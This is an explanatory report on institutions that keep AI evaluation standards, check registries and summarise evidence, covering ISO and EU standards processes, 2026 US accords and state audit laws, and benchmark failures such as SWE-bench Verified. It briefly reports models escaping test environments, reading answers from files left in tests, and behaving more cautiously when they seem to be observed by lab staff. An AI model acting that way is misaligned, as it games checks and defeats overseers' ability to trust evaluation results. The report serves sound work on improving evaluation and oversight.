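# Independent bodies that maintain AI evaluation standards, check registries and summarise evidence

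## What these bodies do and who does the work now

A standing body for AI evaluation is a permanent institution, with its own staff, rules and budget, that helps other people judge AI systems. It keeps evaluation standards current, checks the quality of entries that companies and testers file in public registries, and writes plain summaries of the evidence for decision-makers such as ministers, regulators or hospital managers. Medicine, climate science and financial audit have had institutions that do some of these jobs for decades. In AI, as of December 2026, governments, companies, non-profits and a few new state offices each do part of the work, and no institution does all three jobs.

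### One purchase, three questions

Suppose a labour ministry is deciding whether to buy an AI system that sorts unemployment benefit claims and flags those that look fraudulent. The developer (the company that built the system) offers a high score on a well-known test. As the deployer (the organisation that would use the system), the ministry cannot do much with that score until its officials know whether the test is a valid measure for this kind of job, whether they can trust the published result, and what this result and everyone else's show together.

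An *evaluation* is a planned test or study of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or what follows from its use. The developer's score comes from a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A benchmark may have very little to do with benefit claims. A system that answers exam questions well can still misread a payslip, or flag honest claimants because they have changed jobs a lot. Specialists still find it very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they intend, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

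An *evaluation standard* is an agreed document on how to design, run or report an evaluation. A useful one for the ministry would require the developer to test the system on claims like those the ministry receives, name the exact version tested, and count honest claimants wrongly flagged separately from frauds missed. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that a finding should hold only for the version, users and conditions that the evaluator examined, and not automatically for another workplace or population. They give the example of a model that can both draft emails and screen job applicants, where perhaps only the screening needs an outside evaluator.

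A *registry* is a public, structured list of records, called entries. An entry might contain the plan and result of one evaluation. If the developer had entered its tests in a registry before running them, the ministry could see whether the high score was the only attempt or the best of nine. This works only if somebody checks the entries, because otherwise the registry just publishes whatever companies submit.

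An *audit* is a check of claims or practices against stated criteria that ends in a documented conclusion. An evaluator would measure how often the system flags an honest claimant, while an auditor would check whether the developer ran the tests it described and whether the safeguards it advertises work. In practice the two overlap. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecoms and internet policy, lists audit questions in *Independent Evaluations* (2024). They include whether the system is fit for its likely use, how good the data is, and whether somebody with real authority and no part in building the system reviewed it.

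*Accreditation* is formal recognition by an outside authority that an evaluator or certifier is competent and impartial. The ministry needs it because its officials have never heard of the firm named on the test report.

The remaining task is to combine and summarise the results. A *systematic review* is a study that finds, appraises and combines all the evidence on a question by a method fixed in advance, which makes it harder for reviewers to drop inconvenient studies once they have seen them. Few ministers will read such a review, so someone has to explain the findings, and how far to rely on them, in a short plain summary for readers without technical training.

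### Rules, tests, checks and summaries

People discussing "independent AI evaluation" tend to conflate four roles: writing the rules, running the tests, checking the testers, and summarising everyone's findings. A standing body does all of these except run the tests, which it leaves to others.

There are good reasons to separate testing from writing standards, summarising evidence and certifying testers. An organisation that tests AI systems and writes the rules for testing has little incentive to say that the rules measure the wrong thing. If it also summarises the field, it has to assess its own results. Testers can't vouch for themselves either, which is why Kalkar and colleagues want other institutions to certify them, validate methods, and grant or withdraw official status. They would also have lawmakers, not testers, decide which risks deserve regulation.

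In American financial reporting, separate organisations do these jobs. The Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the accounting rules, private firms audit the accounts, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms. In AI, a single developer often chooses the test, runs it, vouches for it and writes the summary.

### The case for and against self-assessment

Developers can do all this because they hold the model, data and logs that a tester needs. According to Kalkar and colleagues, frontier companies therefore largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret it. These researchers all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a stake in the answer.

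Each of those choices can bias a result without anyone lying. The labour ministry's developer can pick a benchmark that suits its system. It can hire an evaluator who hopes to be hired again next year, allow a week for a job that needs two months, and publish three favourable findings out of ten, so that the ministry sees only those three. People who assess their own work may also go easier on it without intending to, a concern NTIA raised in 2024.

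Outside evaluators do not solve this problem by themselves, since they mostly come in when the developer invites or pays them. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers restricting evaluators' access to model details and demanding very fast turnarounds. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in their labs, and there is already disagreement over what those evaluators may publish.

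Buyers are in the weakest position of anyone, and a buyer that depends on a vendor for data can hardly check that vendor's test scores. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency depended on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data from its algorithmic system. Kalkar and colleagues recount that when the state's Office of the Auditor General asked for data, the agency failed to supply it completely, credibly or on time, and later audits suffered.

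Developers base their case for evaluating their own models on expertise, security and speed. The people who built a model know roughly where it fails, and they can look at material that no outsider sees. NTIA accepted this argument, and in 2024 found internal evaluations more mature and robust than independent ones. Two trade associations also argued that firms will look less hard for problems if they have to publish their internal reviews. The pool of qualified outsiders is small and overlaps heavily with the frontier companies' own staff and contractors, which supports the developers' argument about expertise but weakens the claim that outsiders are detached.

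Each outsider given deep access to a powerful model adds a security risk, because they might leak the model or a way to misuse it. Kalkar and colleagues consider this concern legitimate and propose vetting, confidentiality duties and controlled rooms for sensitive material. In its comments to NTIA, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, suggested that a lab that cannot safely let outsiders in should test internally, but state publicly which dangerous capabilities it looks for, how it looks for them, and what it would do if it found one.

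The objection about speed is harder to answer. A finding goes out of date when the version changes, and an in-house team can start retesting the same day, while an outside team has to arrange access again. In a Quinnipiac poll that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 86 per cent of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards even if AI development slowed down. But respondents gave up nothing by accepting a hypothetical delay, and a regulator cannot tell from their answers how long a delay is worth having.

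Expertise and security are good reasons for developers to test their own systems first and thoroughly, and for somebody to vet any outsiders who test them afterwards, but they don't justify excluding outsiders. NTIA reached roughly the same conclusion, treating self-assessment as a starting point that is unlikely to be enough. The incidents of 2026 fit this view. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each disclosed that models had got beyond their test environments. The companies deserve credit for reporting these cases, but outsiders have mostly had to take their word for how many there were.

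### Where things stand in December 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino describes the four layers of control that the companies accepted. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

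The accord is not law, but Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The signatories acknowledged that in time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

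The September text had no dates. On 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, the White House published some:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim for a first compliance review by the board committee.

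The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no binding deadline, as Stan (2026) pointed out on 6 December in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

The companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, which is odd because an audit needs criteria. The auditor's task has also become less clear. In September it was to assess whether the controls work. In the December statement, which Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, it is "to monitor model safety", which could mean running tests rather than auditing. The companies, which agreed to meet regularly to set shared standards, will write the rules, run the controls and choose who checks them. Trump has suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", Rugaber and colleagues reported,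 but none of the published commitments makes anyone responsible for checking the auditors.

The federal government also reviews frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, under a separate voluntary framework from August. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration does not plan to publish the framework. The labour ministry therefore could not use it to find out what a model had to pass.

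Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to make outside audits compulsory. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. From 2028 they must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, and publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, put the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But the developer writes its own safety framework, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities count as potentially catastrophic. Much of the audit checks whether the developer followed that framework, so an auditor could find full compliance with a weak one. The act requires auditors to be competent and financially independent, but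 it names no authority to decide which ones are.

New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, requires large developers to register with the state, publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours. They must also state how far third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but they need not use any. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, DIGIT, opened registration in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Before Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the law firm Akerman observed that neither New York nor California, whose SB 53 requires similar frameworks, had a clear way to verify that developers follow them. New York has since begun to address this. A new research centre at SUNY Binghamton will evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review the frameworks, 張 (2026)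 reported in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*.

California's governor signed two further laws in September 2026, as CIO Dive reported. SB 813 lets the state designate qualified evaluators as independent verification organizations (IVOs), which developers can choose to use. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

Little of this would help the labour ministry. The Illinois audits concern catastrophic risk, which Levi and colleagues explain is the risk that a model helps cause a single incident that kills or badly injures more than 50 people or destroys property worth more than $1 billion. A few thousand wrongly stopped benefit payments fall far below that threshold. Kalkar and colleagues worry that the field will become very good at answering developers' questions but remain poor at supporting the organisations that deploy AI. A Connecticut pilot is closer to what the ministry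 needs, with up to five approved IVOs assessing AI systems against risk standards set by the state.

### Who does which job

Outside AI, established institutions do each of these jobs. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards, ClinicalTrials.gov is the US government's registry of clinical trials, Cochrane is a network that reviews medical evidence, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments. Their nearest AI counterparts include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government centre, and the International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts writes for policymakers. Registries are the least developed part in AI. New York is registering developers and California will register auditors, but neither registry records evaluations.

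| Institution | Keeps evaluation standards | Checks registry entries | Summarises evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In AI** | | | |
| CAISI | Yes, as voluntary guidance | No | No |
| New York's DIGIT office | No | Partly: registers developers | No |
| California Government Operations Agency | Partly: criteria for IVOs, due by 2028 | Planned: registry of AI auditors, by 2029 | No |
| International AI Safety Report | No | No | Yes |
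| **Outside AI** | | | |
| ISO | Yes, across industries (and for AI) | No | No |
| ClinicalTrials.gov | No | Yes, staff review entries | No |
| Cochrane | Only for its own reviews | No | Yes, with plain summaries |
| IPCC | No | No | Yes, with summaries for policymakers |
| PCAOB | Yes, for audits of listed companies | Partly: registers and inspects audit firms | No |

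## How an evaluation standard is written and revised

A few competent testers could probably draft an evaluation standard for the labour ministry's benefit-claims system in a month. It takes much longer to get developers, deployers, regulators and benefit claimants to accept one text, which then has to be revised as the system changes. International standards bodies have detailed rules for reaching agreement and often need about three years. Governments have started to publish guidance on AI testing more quickly, but fewer people have a say in it.

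### From proposal to publication

ISO writes its AI standards together with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology. Both have national standards bodies as members, and only these bodies vote. ISO/IEC (2026) reissued their procedures as a single rulebook, the 21st edition of the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*. Within a committee, a country is either a participating member, which must vote on every formal ballot, or an observer, which can comment.

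The usual sequence is:

1. A national body, or another organisation with the right to do so, proposes a standard. Participating members have 12 weeks to vote. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and four or five countries (depending on the committee's size) must also nominate experts to do the work.
2. A working group of these experts writes a working draft.
3. The whole committee comments on a committee draft, normally for eight weeks. Further drafts follow until the chair judges that there is consensus.
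4. Every national body, inside the committee or not, has 12 weeks to vote on an enquiry draft.
5. They vote again, for six weeks, on a final draft that nobody may now change in substance. The committee can skip this vote if the enquiry draft passed and needs no technical changes.
6. ISO and IEC publish the standard within another six weeks.

Consensus here means that no important interest group keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue. The committee's leaders decide whether consensus has been reached. Opponents have a right to be heard and can appeal, but they have no veto.

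In each of the last two votes, a draft must pass two tests. At least two-thirds of the participating members' votes must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. Abstentions don't count, and neither do votes against without technical comments. For example, if 30 participating members vote and no other country does, a result of 21 to 9 passes the first test with 70 per cent in favour but fails the second with 30 per cent against.

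Consultation and voting take 38 weeks by default, not counting the time spent drafting and answering comments. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the final vote after 36 months, although a committee can ask for one extension of up to a year. The limit excludes time spent on interlaboratory testing, in which several laboratories try the same method to see whether they get the same result.

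Each published document carries a stability date, until which users can expect it to stay unchanged. For a first edition, this date can be at most five years after publication. Before then the committee has to confirm, revise or withdraw the document, and if it confirms the document, the next date can be up to 12 years later. A committee could therefore publish an AI testing standard in 2026, confirm it in 2031 and leave it unchanged until 2043. The committee alone decides whether to review a document earlier.

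ISO and IEC also have quicker types of document:

| Document | Purpose | Votes needed | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| International standard | Settled subjects | Two-thirds of participating members, with at most a quarter of all votes against at the enquiry and final votes | Within 5 years, then up to 12 years after each confirmation |
| Technical specification | Subjects still under development | Two-thirds of participating members, in an eight-week final ballot | Same as for a standard |
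| Publicly available specification | Urgent market needs | Simple majority of participating members, in an eight-week ballot | Conversion or withdrawal within 6 years |

ISO and IEC can adopt another organisation's document as a publicly available specification, and the committee's chair can call the ballot. A standing body could use this route to turn its own test method into an international document within a few months. However, ISO and IEC allow competing specifications on the same subject, so a developer might be able to pick the one that suits its model.

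### What the AI committee has produced

ISO and IEC set up SC 42, their joint committee for AI, in 2017. Two of its documents on testing are technical specifications, which suit a subject that changes this fast. ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022 covers how to measure the performance of classifiers, systems that sort things into categories, such as the ministry's system for separating suspicious claims from ordinary ones. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025 gives an overview of testing AI systems. An evaluator could use TS 4213 to report both kinds of error properly, but the ministry would still have to decide how many wrongly flagged claimants are too many.

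ISO/IEC 42006:2025 is a full international standard for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems (their policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI) against another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. It adds AI-specific requirements, for example on auditors' competence, to the general rules for certifiers. This partly solves the ministry's problem of not knowing the firm named on a report. But the certificate covers how the developer manages its work, so a developer can be certified and still sell a system that misreads payslips.

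### Europe's missed deadline

The EU made its AI legislation depend on standards that did not yet exist. Most duties in its AI Act concern high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, law enforcement and decisions on public benefits. The act states these duties in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If the Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. The Commission calls this "presumption of conformity".

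CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. According to the JRC, the European Commission's research service, the Commission sent its first formal request for standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. The committee missed its deadline of the end of April 2025. The act's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026, so companies faced the prospect of having to comply without the standards that explain how.

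In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts before the working groups gave final comments. A draft that passed the public enquiry would skip the formal vote, and comments from the enquiry would go into the next version. The aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The Commission again pressed for the "long-overdue" standards at the committee's meeting that November, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

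The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises governance, documentation and control over a system's life. It passed in June 2026 and was published by the end of July, 38 months after the original request. The Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October, Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported. As of July, standards for risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still to come, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Legislators postponed the deadline, partly because the standards were not ready. The amended act is now expected to take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), as updated in October 2026.

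The emergency measures allowed a standard to be published, but they postponed some of the argument, because critics who commented on time during the enquiry still have to wait for the second version. Postponing it is reasonable if the second version comes soon. CEN and CENELEC promised to start preparing that version immediately after publication, but gave no date for finishing it.

### Guidance that governments write themselves

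A government agency can avoid most of these steps by publishing voluntary guidance. The US centre CAISI, now called CAISSI, is part of NIST, the country's standards and measurement agency. Its guidance on benchmark evaluation, NIST AI 800-2, appeared as an initial public draft. Outsiders can comment on such a draft, but the agency decides what to change, and a new administration can redirect the agency. The guidance helps evaluators match a test to its purpose and design the procedure for running it. Three principles guide that design: results should be comparable, they should hold outside the test, and costs should be controlled.

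In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on this draft with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Institutes from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU worked on the document, which is for third-party evaluators who run existing benchmarks with automatic scoring. Evaluators should first write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. They should then inspect the benchmark's questions and consider whether the questions are too easy to separate the best models and whether a model may have seen them in training.

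The network's most specific advice is to split the questions into three separate sets. Evaluators often have to adjust their instructions and settings to bring out a model's abilities, a process called capability elicitation. If they tune on the same questions that produce the final score, the score will overstate those abilities. With 1,000 old benefit claims, an evaluator might examine 4 by hand, tune on 750 and keep 246 unseen for the reported result. The proportions are only a rule of thumb, since a very large benchmark needs a much smaller share for tuning.

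Evaluators should also run each question several times, report the uncertainty, keep full logs and record the model's version and settings. If an AI model does the grading, they should compare a sample of its grades with human grades. They should look for cheating, such as a model reading the answers from a file left in the test environment. They should also report any sign that a model has detected that it is being tested, because it may behave differently in ordinary use.

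The document does not cover building benchmarks, interpreting results, trying to break a system's safeguards, or studying how much AI helps people do a task. It only partly covers agents, which are systems that take a series of actions with little supervision. An evaluator could follow most of the advice if the ministry's system only marked claims as suspicious, but would need more guidance if it also opened case files, wrote to employers and suspended payments.

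The network also left open whether cheaper, cut-down versions of evaluations are good practice, what evaluators with little money should do first, and how to measure a model's awareness of a test when the model never mentions it. France's institute has since suggested that evaluators with little money work out which decision the results will inform and what result would change it, then start with light tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says agents will get particular attention next.

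The members completed the document around a meeting in Seoul, 20 months after the network was founded. Industry leaders and civil society organisations also attended the meeting. The members agreed on the document among themselves, without national ballots like ISO's. It contains far more usable detail on testing than EN 18286, which serves a different purpose. But most countries took no part in the process, and evaluators face no penalty for ignoring the document.

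### A checklist from medicine

Medical research has a different kind of standard in CONSORT, a checklist of what to report about a randomised trial, which assigns patients to treatments by chance. Researchers and journal editors published the first version in 1996. For the latest version, *CONSORT 2025 Statement*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) first searched the literature and built a database of evidence on what the checklist should contain. They then put the possible changes to 317 people in a Delphi survey, in which participants rate proposals, see how the group rated them and rate them again. After three rounds, 30 invited experts met online for two days to discuss the results.

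The new checklist has 30 items. The team added seven, revised three, deleted one, and created an open science section for stating where readers can find the trial's registration, plan and data. Anyone who disagrees with an item can look up the evidence behind it, which is rarely possible with a committee compromise. The weakness of the process is that the organisers choose whom to invite to settle the final text.

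CONSORT works through journals, many of which ask authors to submit a completed checklist. A Cochrane review by Turner and colleagues (2012) found that trials in journals endorsing CONSORT were reported more completely, though often still poorly. A reporting checklist for AI wouldn't fix a bad test, but it would let readers see that the test was bad. It would also probably last longer than a testing standard. An instruction to name the exact version tested will be as useful in 2030 as it is now, while advice on settings may be outdated by the next model. The previous version of CONSORT, from 2010, was still of use after 15 years.

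### Who sits on the committees

Only countries vote at ISO, but the experts who write the drafts may work for companies. A company with offices in ten countries can offer an expert to each country's national body. National bodies are supposed to take account of all relevant interests in their countries. A committee can also limit the number of experts per country, but this does not limit how many of them work for AI developers.

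ISO doesn't pay the experts, which makes this worse. Someone who gives one day a week to a 36-month project spends about 150 days on it. A large developer will hardly notice, but for a charity that advises benefit claimants, that is two-thirds of an employee's working year. The charity could try to join through a liaison, which lets non-profit organisations comment and send people to working groups. Two-thirds of the participating members who vote would have to approve this, and the charity would have no vote.

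In Europe, the argument about industry's influence reached the EU's Ombudsman. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained in July 2025 that "a few large companies" dominated the writing of AI standards. Because harmonised standards have legal effect, it wanted the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients. The Commission replied that it monitors the work closely, with seven officials registered as observers, but has no power over the technical content. Its digital department had already told the group that it held no documents showing who the experts work for. On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman closed the case without finding maladministration, but asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

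Outsiders can't easily judge how far the complaint is justified, because the affiliations are not public and projects stay confidential while they are under way, as the European trade union confederation ETUC notes in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Other interests are present. ETUC attends the committee's meetings, and the consumer organisation ANEC worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. But one would need the minutes to know whose drafting survived.

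Some standards systems limit the share of voting members who can come from any one interest group. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards developers in the United States, normally expects no single group to make up a majority of the body that votes on a standard, or more than a third if the standard concerns safety. Such a limit works only if somebody checks which group each member belongs to. For example, an independent consultant whose main client is an AI developer should count as industry.

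The other side replies that standards written without industry go unused, and this argument has some force. Developers know which data a system logs, what a test costs and which requirements a customer can easily get around. Companies will ignore a voluntary standard that asks for records no system keeps. This is a good reason to give developers seats and let them comment on every draft, but they don't need a majority to do either. The argument is weaker when a law or a large buyer requires the standard, because companies will then have to follow it whether or not they wrote it, although they will also have to follow its mistakes.

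### A revision rule for a model every two months

Suppose a standing body publishes version 1.0.0 of a standard for evaluating AI systems that screen benefit claims. The core says what to measure and what to report, and an annex lists the tests, settings and sample sizes. The revision rule might be:

- The body reviews the annex every six months and the core every two years, on dates printed on the cover.
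- It opens an early review within two weeks if leading systems score too close to the maximum to tell apart, if test questions turn up in training data, if a system exploits a loophole, or if a system that passed does serious harm in use.
- Anyone can comment for three weeks on a change to the annex, and for eight weeks on a change to the core.
- The first digit of the version number goes up when old and new results are no longer comparable, the second for additions and the third for small corrections. The network recommends a similar scheme for evaluations themselves.
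- A public log gives the evidence for each change, who asked for it and who employs them, and why the body rejected any objections.

Suppose that developers release a major model every two months, starting in January. If the body takes two weeks to open a review, two to draft a change, three to collect comments and one to decide, it needs eight weeks in total. A change prompted by the January model would be ready at about the time the March model is released. Developers would release 18 models in the 36 months that ISO allows for developing a standard, and another 30 between its publication and the latest possible date for its first review.

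A new model release should not force a review by itself. If it did, the annex would change six times a year and the ministry could hardly compare two suppliers. Suppose a model released in January exposes no problem with the test, but one released in March gets nearly every test claim right. The body adds harder claims in May and publishes version 1.1.0, and evaluators can still compare scores on the old claims. In July a model finds the answers in a file in the test environment. Removing the file is a small repair, but earlier scores may be inflated, so in September the body publishes version 2.0.0, the year's only break in comparability, and lists the results that need a new test.

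During those eight weeks in summer, evaluators would be using a test known to be faulty, so the body has to publish a warning on the day it confirms the loophole. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly propose that each audit finding should list its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one fails. Under that rule, a report that assumed the ministry's system had no access to the answers would lapse when the warning was published, without waiting for September.

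The three-week comment period is the part most open to abuse, because a developer can assign five people to it and the claimants' charity can't. The body could pay a few outside groups to respond, and take late comments at the next scheduled review, which is never more than six months away. The body would also need its own staff, because the two scheduled annex reviews and two early ones in this example would take up to 32 weeks of the year, which is too much to ask of volunteers whose employers can call them back.

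## How test methods are validated, versioned and withdrawn

The annex in the benefit-claims example names particular tests, and a test can stop measuring anything useful while the standard still requires it. The ministry would see no difference, because systems would still get scores and developers would still publish them. A standing body can detect most of these failures with simple arithmetic and patient checking. Deciding who may withdraw a test that everybody uses is harder.

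### Four ways a test fails

*Saturation* means that the leading systems score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer rank them. If every supplier gets between 97 and 99 per cent on 500 old claims, each made only 5 to 15 mistakes, and luck could explain much of the difference. METR, a non-profit evaluator, ran into this problem with its *time horizon*, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that models had nearly saturated the tasks, few of which were very long.

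*Contamination* means that questions or answers from the test have got into a model's training data. If a system can solve a share s of the questions on its own, and a share k has leaked, it scores about s + k(1 − s), assuming it reproduces every leaked answer. A system that can solve 70 per cent would score 76 per cent if a fifth of the questions had leaked. Evaluators can check for contamination by comparing scores on old and new questions. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest site and none of ten recent ones.

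The answer key can also be wrong. If it is wrong for 25 of 500 claims, a system that answers every claim correctly scores 95 per cent. A system that scores 97 per cent must have given at least ten wrong answers that matched the key. This could easily happen at the ministry, because the key would come from caseworkers' past decisions, and a system trained on the same office's files could learn to repeat the caseworkers' mistakes.

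Finally, a test may never have measured what it is named for, which specialists call a lack of *construct validity*. A "fraud detection" test based on past decisions measures agreement with caseworkers, which is only partly fraud detection. METR's time horizon has a milder form of the problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

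Who appears to be asking can also affect a test's validity. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the person seemed to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but a safety test run by people who appear to be lab staff may overstate how careful a system is with everyone else.

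### How far apart two scores must be

Even a sound test has sampling error, because its items are a sample of the claims that a system might meet. The standard error of a score p on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 500 items at 90 per cent, this is √(0.9 × 0.1/500), or 1.3 points. The difference between two independently tested systems has a standard error √2 times as large, or 1.9 points, because both scores have sampling error. The usual 95 per cent level requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.7 points. A score of 92 per cent therefore does not show that a system is better than one that scored 90 per cent.

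The evaluator can compare the two systems more precisely if both process the same 500 claims, because then only the claims on which they disagree matter. If the first system alone is right on b claims and the second alone on c, the standard error of the gap is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, where n is the number of claims. If b is 15 and c is 5, the gap is ten claims, or 2 points, and its standard error is 0.9 points. A gap of about 1.7 points is now enough, so the first system does seem to be better. A standard should therefore require item-by-item results, since nobody can do this calculation from two totals.

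Small samples cause the most trouble at the difficulty level where models are improving. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks were in the one-to-four-hour range, where the leading models made their progress in 2025. If a model solves half of those tasks, the standard error of its success rate is 13 percentage points. METR fits a curve through all its tasks, which helps, but the tasks near a model's limit still strongly influence the estimate.

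Adding items to a test reduces only the sampling error. If 5 per cent of the answer key is wrong, a test with 50,000 items will give a very precise but inaccurate score.

### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code and writes a fix, which has to pass tests that the model can't see. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three reviewing each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. It became a standard benchmark for developers to report scores on when they released a model.

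OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026 and published its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and the company wanted to know whether limits in the models or faults in the problems explained this. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Another team rechecked every fault the engineers reported.

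The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that the bug report didn't. One test imported a function called get_annotation, which the report didn't mention, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for functionality that nobody had requested, and the remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults.

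About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 per cent, are faulty. A model that fixed every bug correctly would therefore score about 84 per cent, so the leading model, at 80.9 per cent, was already close to that maximum.

OpenAI also found that answers had leaked. Its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months, though leaks may not explain all of them. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. For some problems, all three reproduced the original fix or details of the problem text, and Gemini did so when given only a problem's identification number.

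This is strong evidence, and it counts against OpenAI's own models as much as anyone's. However, the audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it would find tests that are too strict but mostly miss tests so lenient that a bad fix passes.

OpenAI, one of the companies that the test ranked, chose the problems to audit, organised the review, judged the results and recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro. Nobody had the authority to withdraw the test for everyone, so OpenAI could only stop reporting its own scores and ask other developers to do the same. Nothing suggests bad faith, but a developer in this position could also drop a test because it had started to fall behind its competitors.

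OpenAI retracted its recommendation of the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, within the year. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In OpenAI's second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers, five to each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken.

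If 30 per cent of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70 per cent, yet one scored 80.3. This is partly because some broken tests are too lenient, which raises scores. For 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, this was the fault the engineers named most often. They considered about a quarter of all tasks broken in other ways, which would put the ceiling near 75 per cent. The best model must have passed some of these by guessing the hidden requirement, following the project's conventions or remembering the answer. A score above the ceiling is a warning sign that any standing body could easily check for.

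In February, OpenAI checked SWE-bench Pro for leaked answers before recommending it, but audited the tests themselves only later. A standing body should do both before recommending a benchmark. It should also let anyone, including developers, submit evidence against a benchmark, and a panel with no members from the companies being scored should decide whether to withdraw it. The withdrawal would then apply to all developers from the same day, and old scores would stay public with a note of what was wrong.

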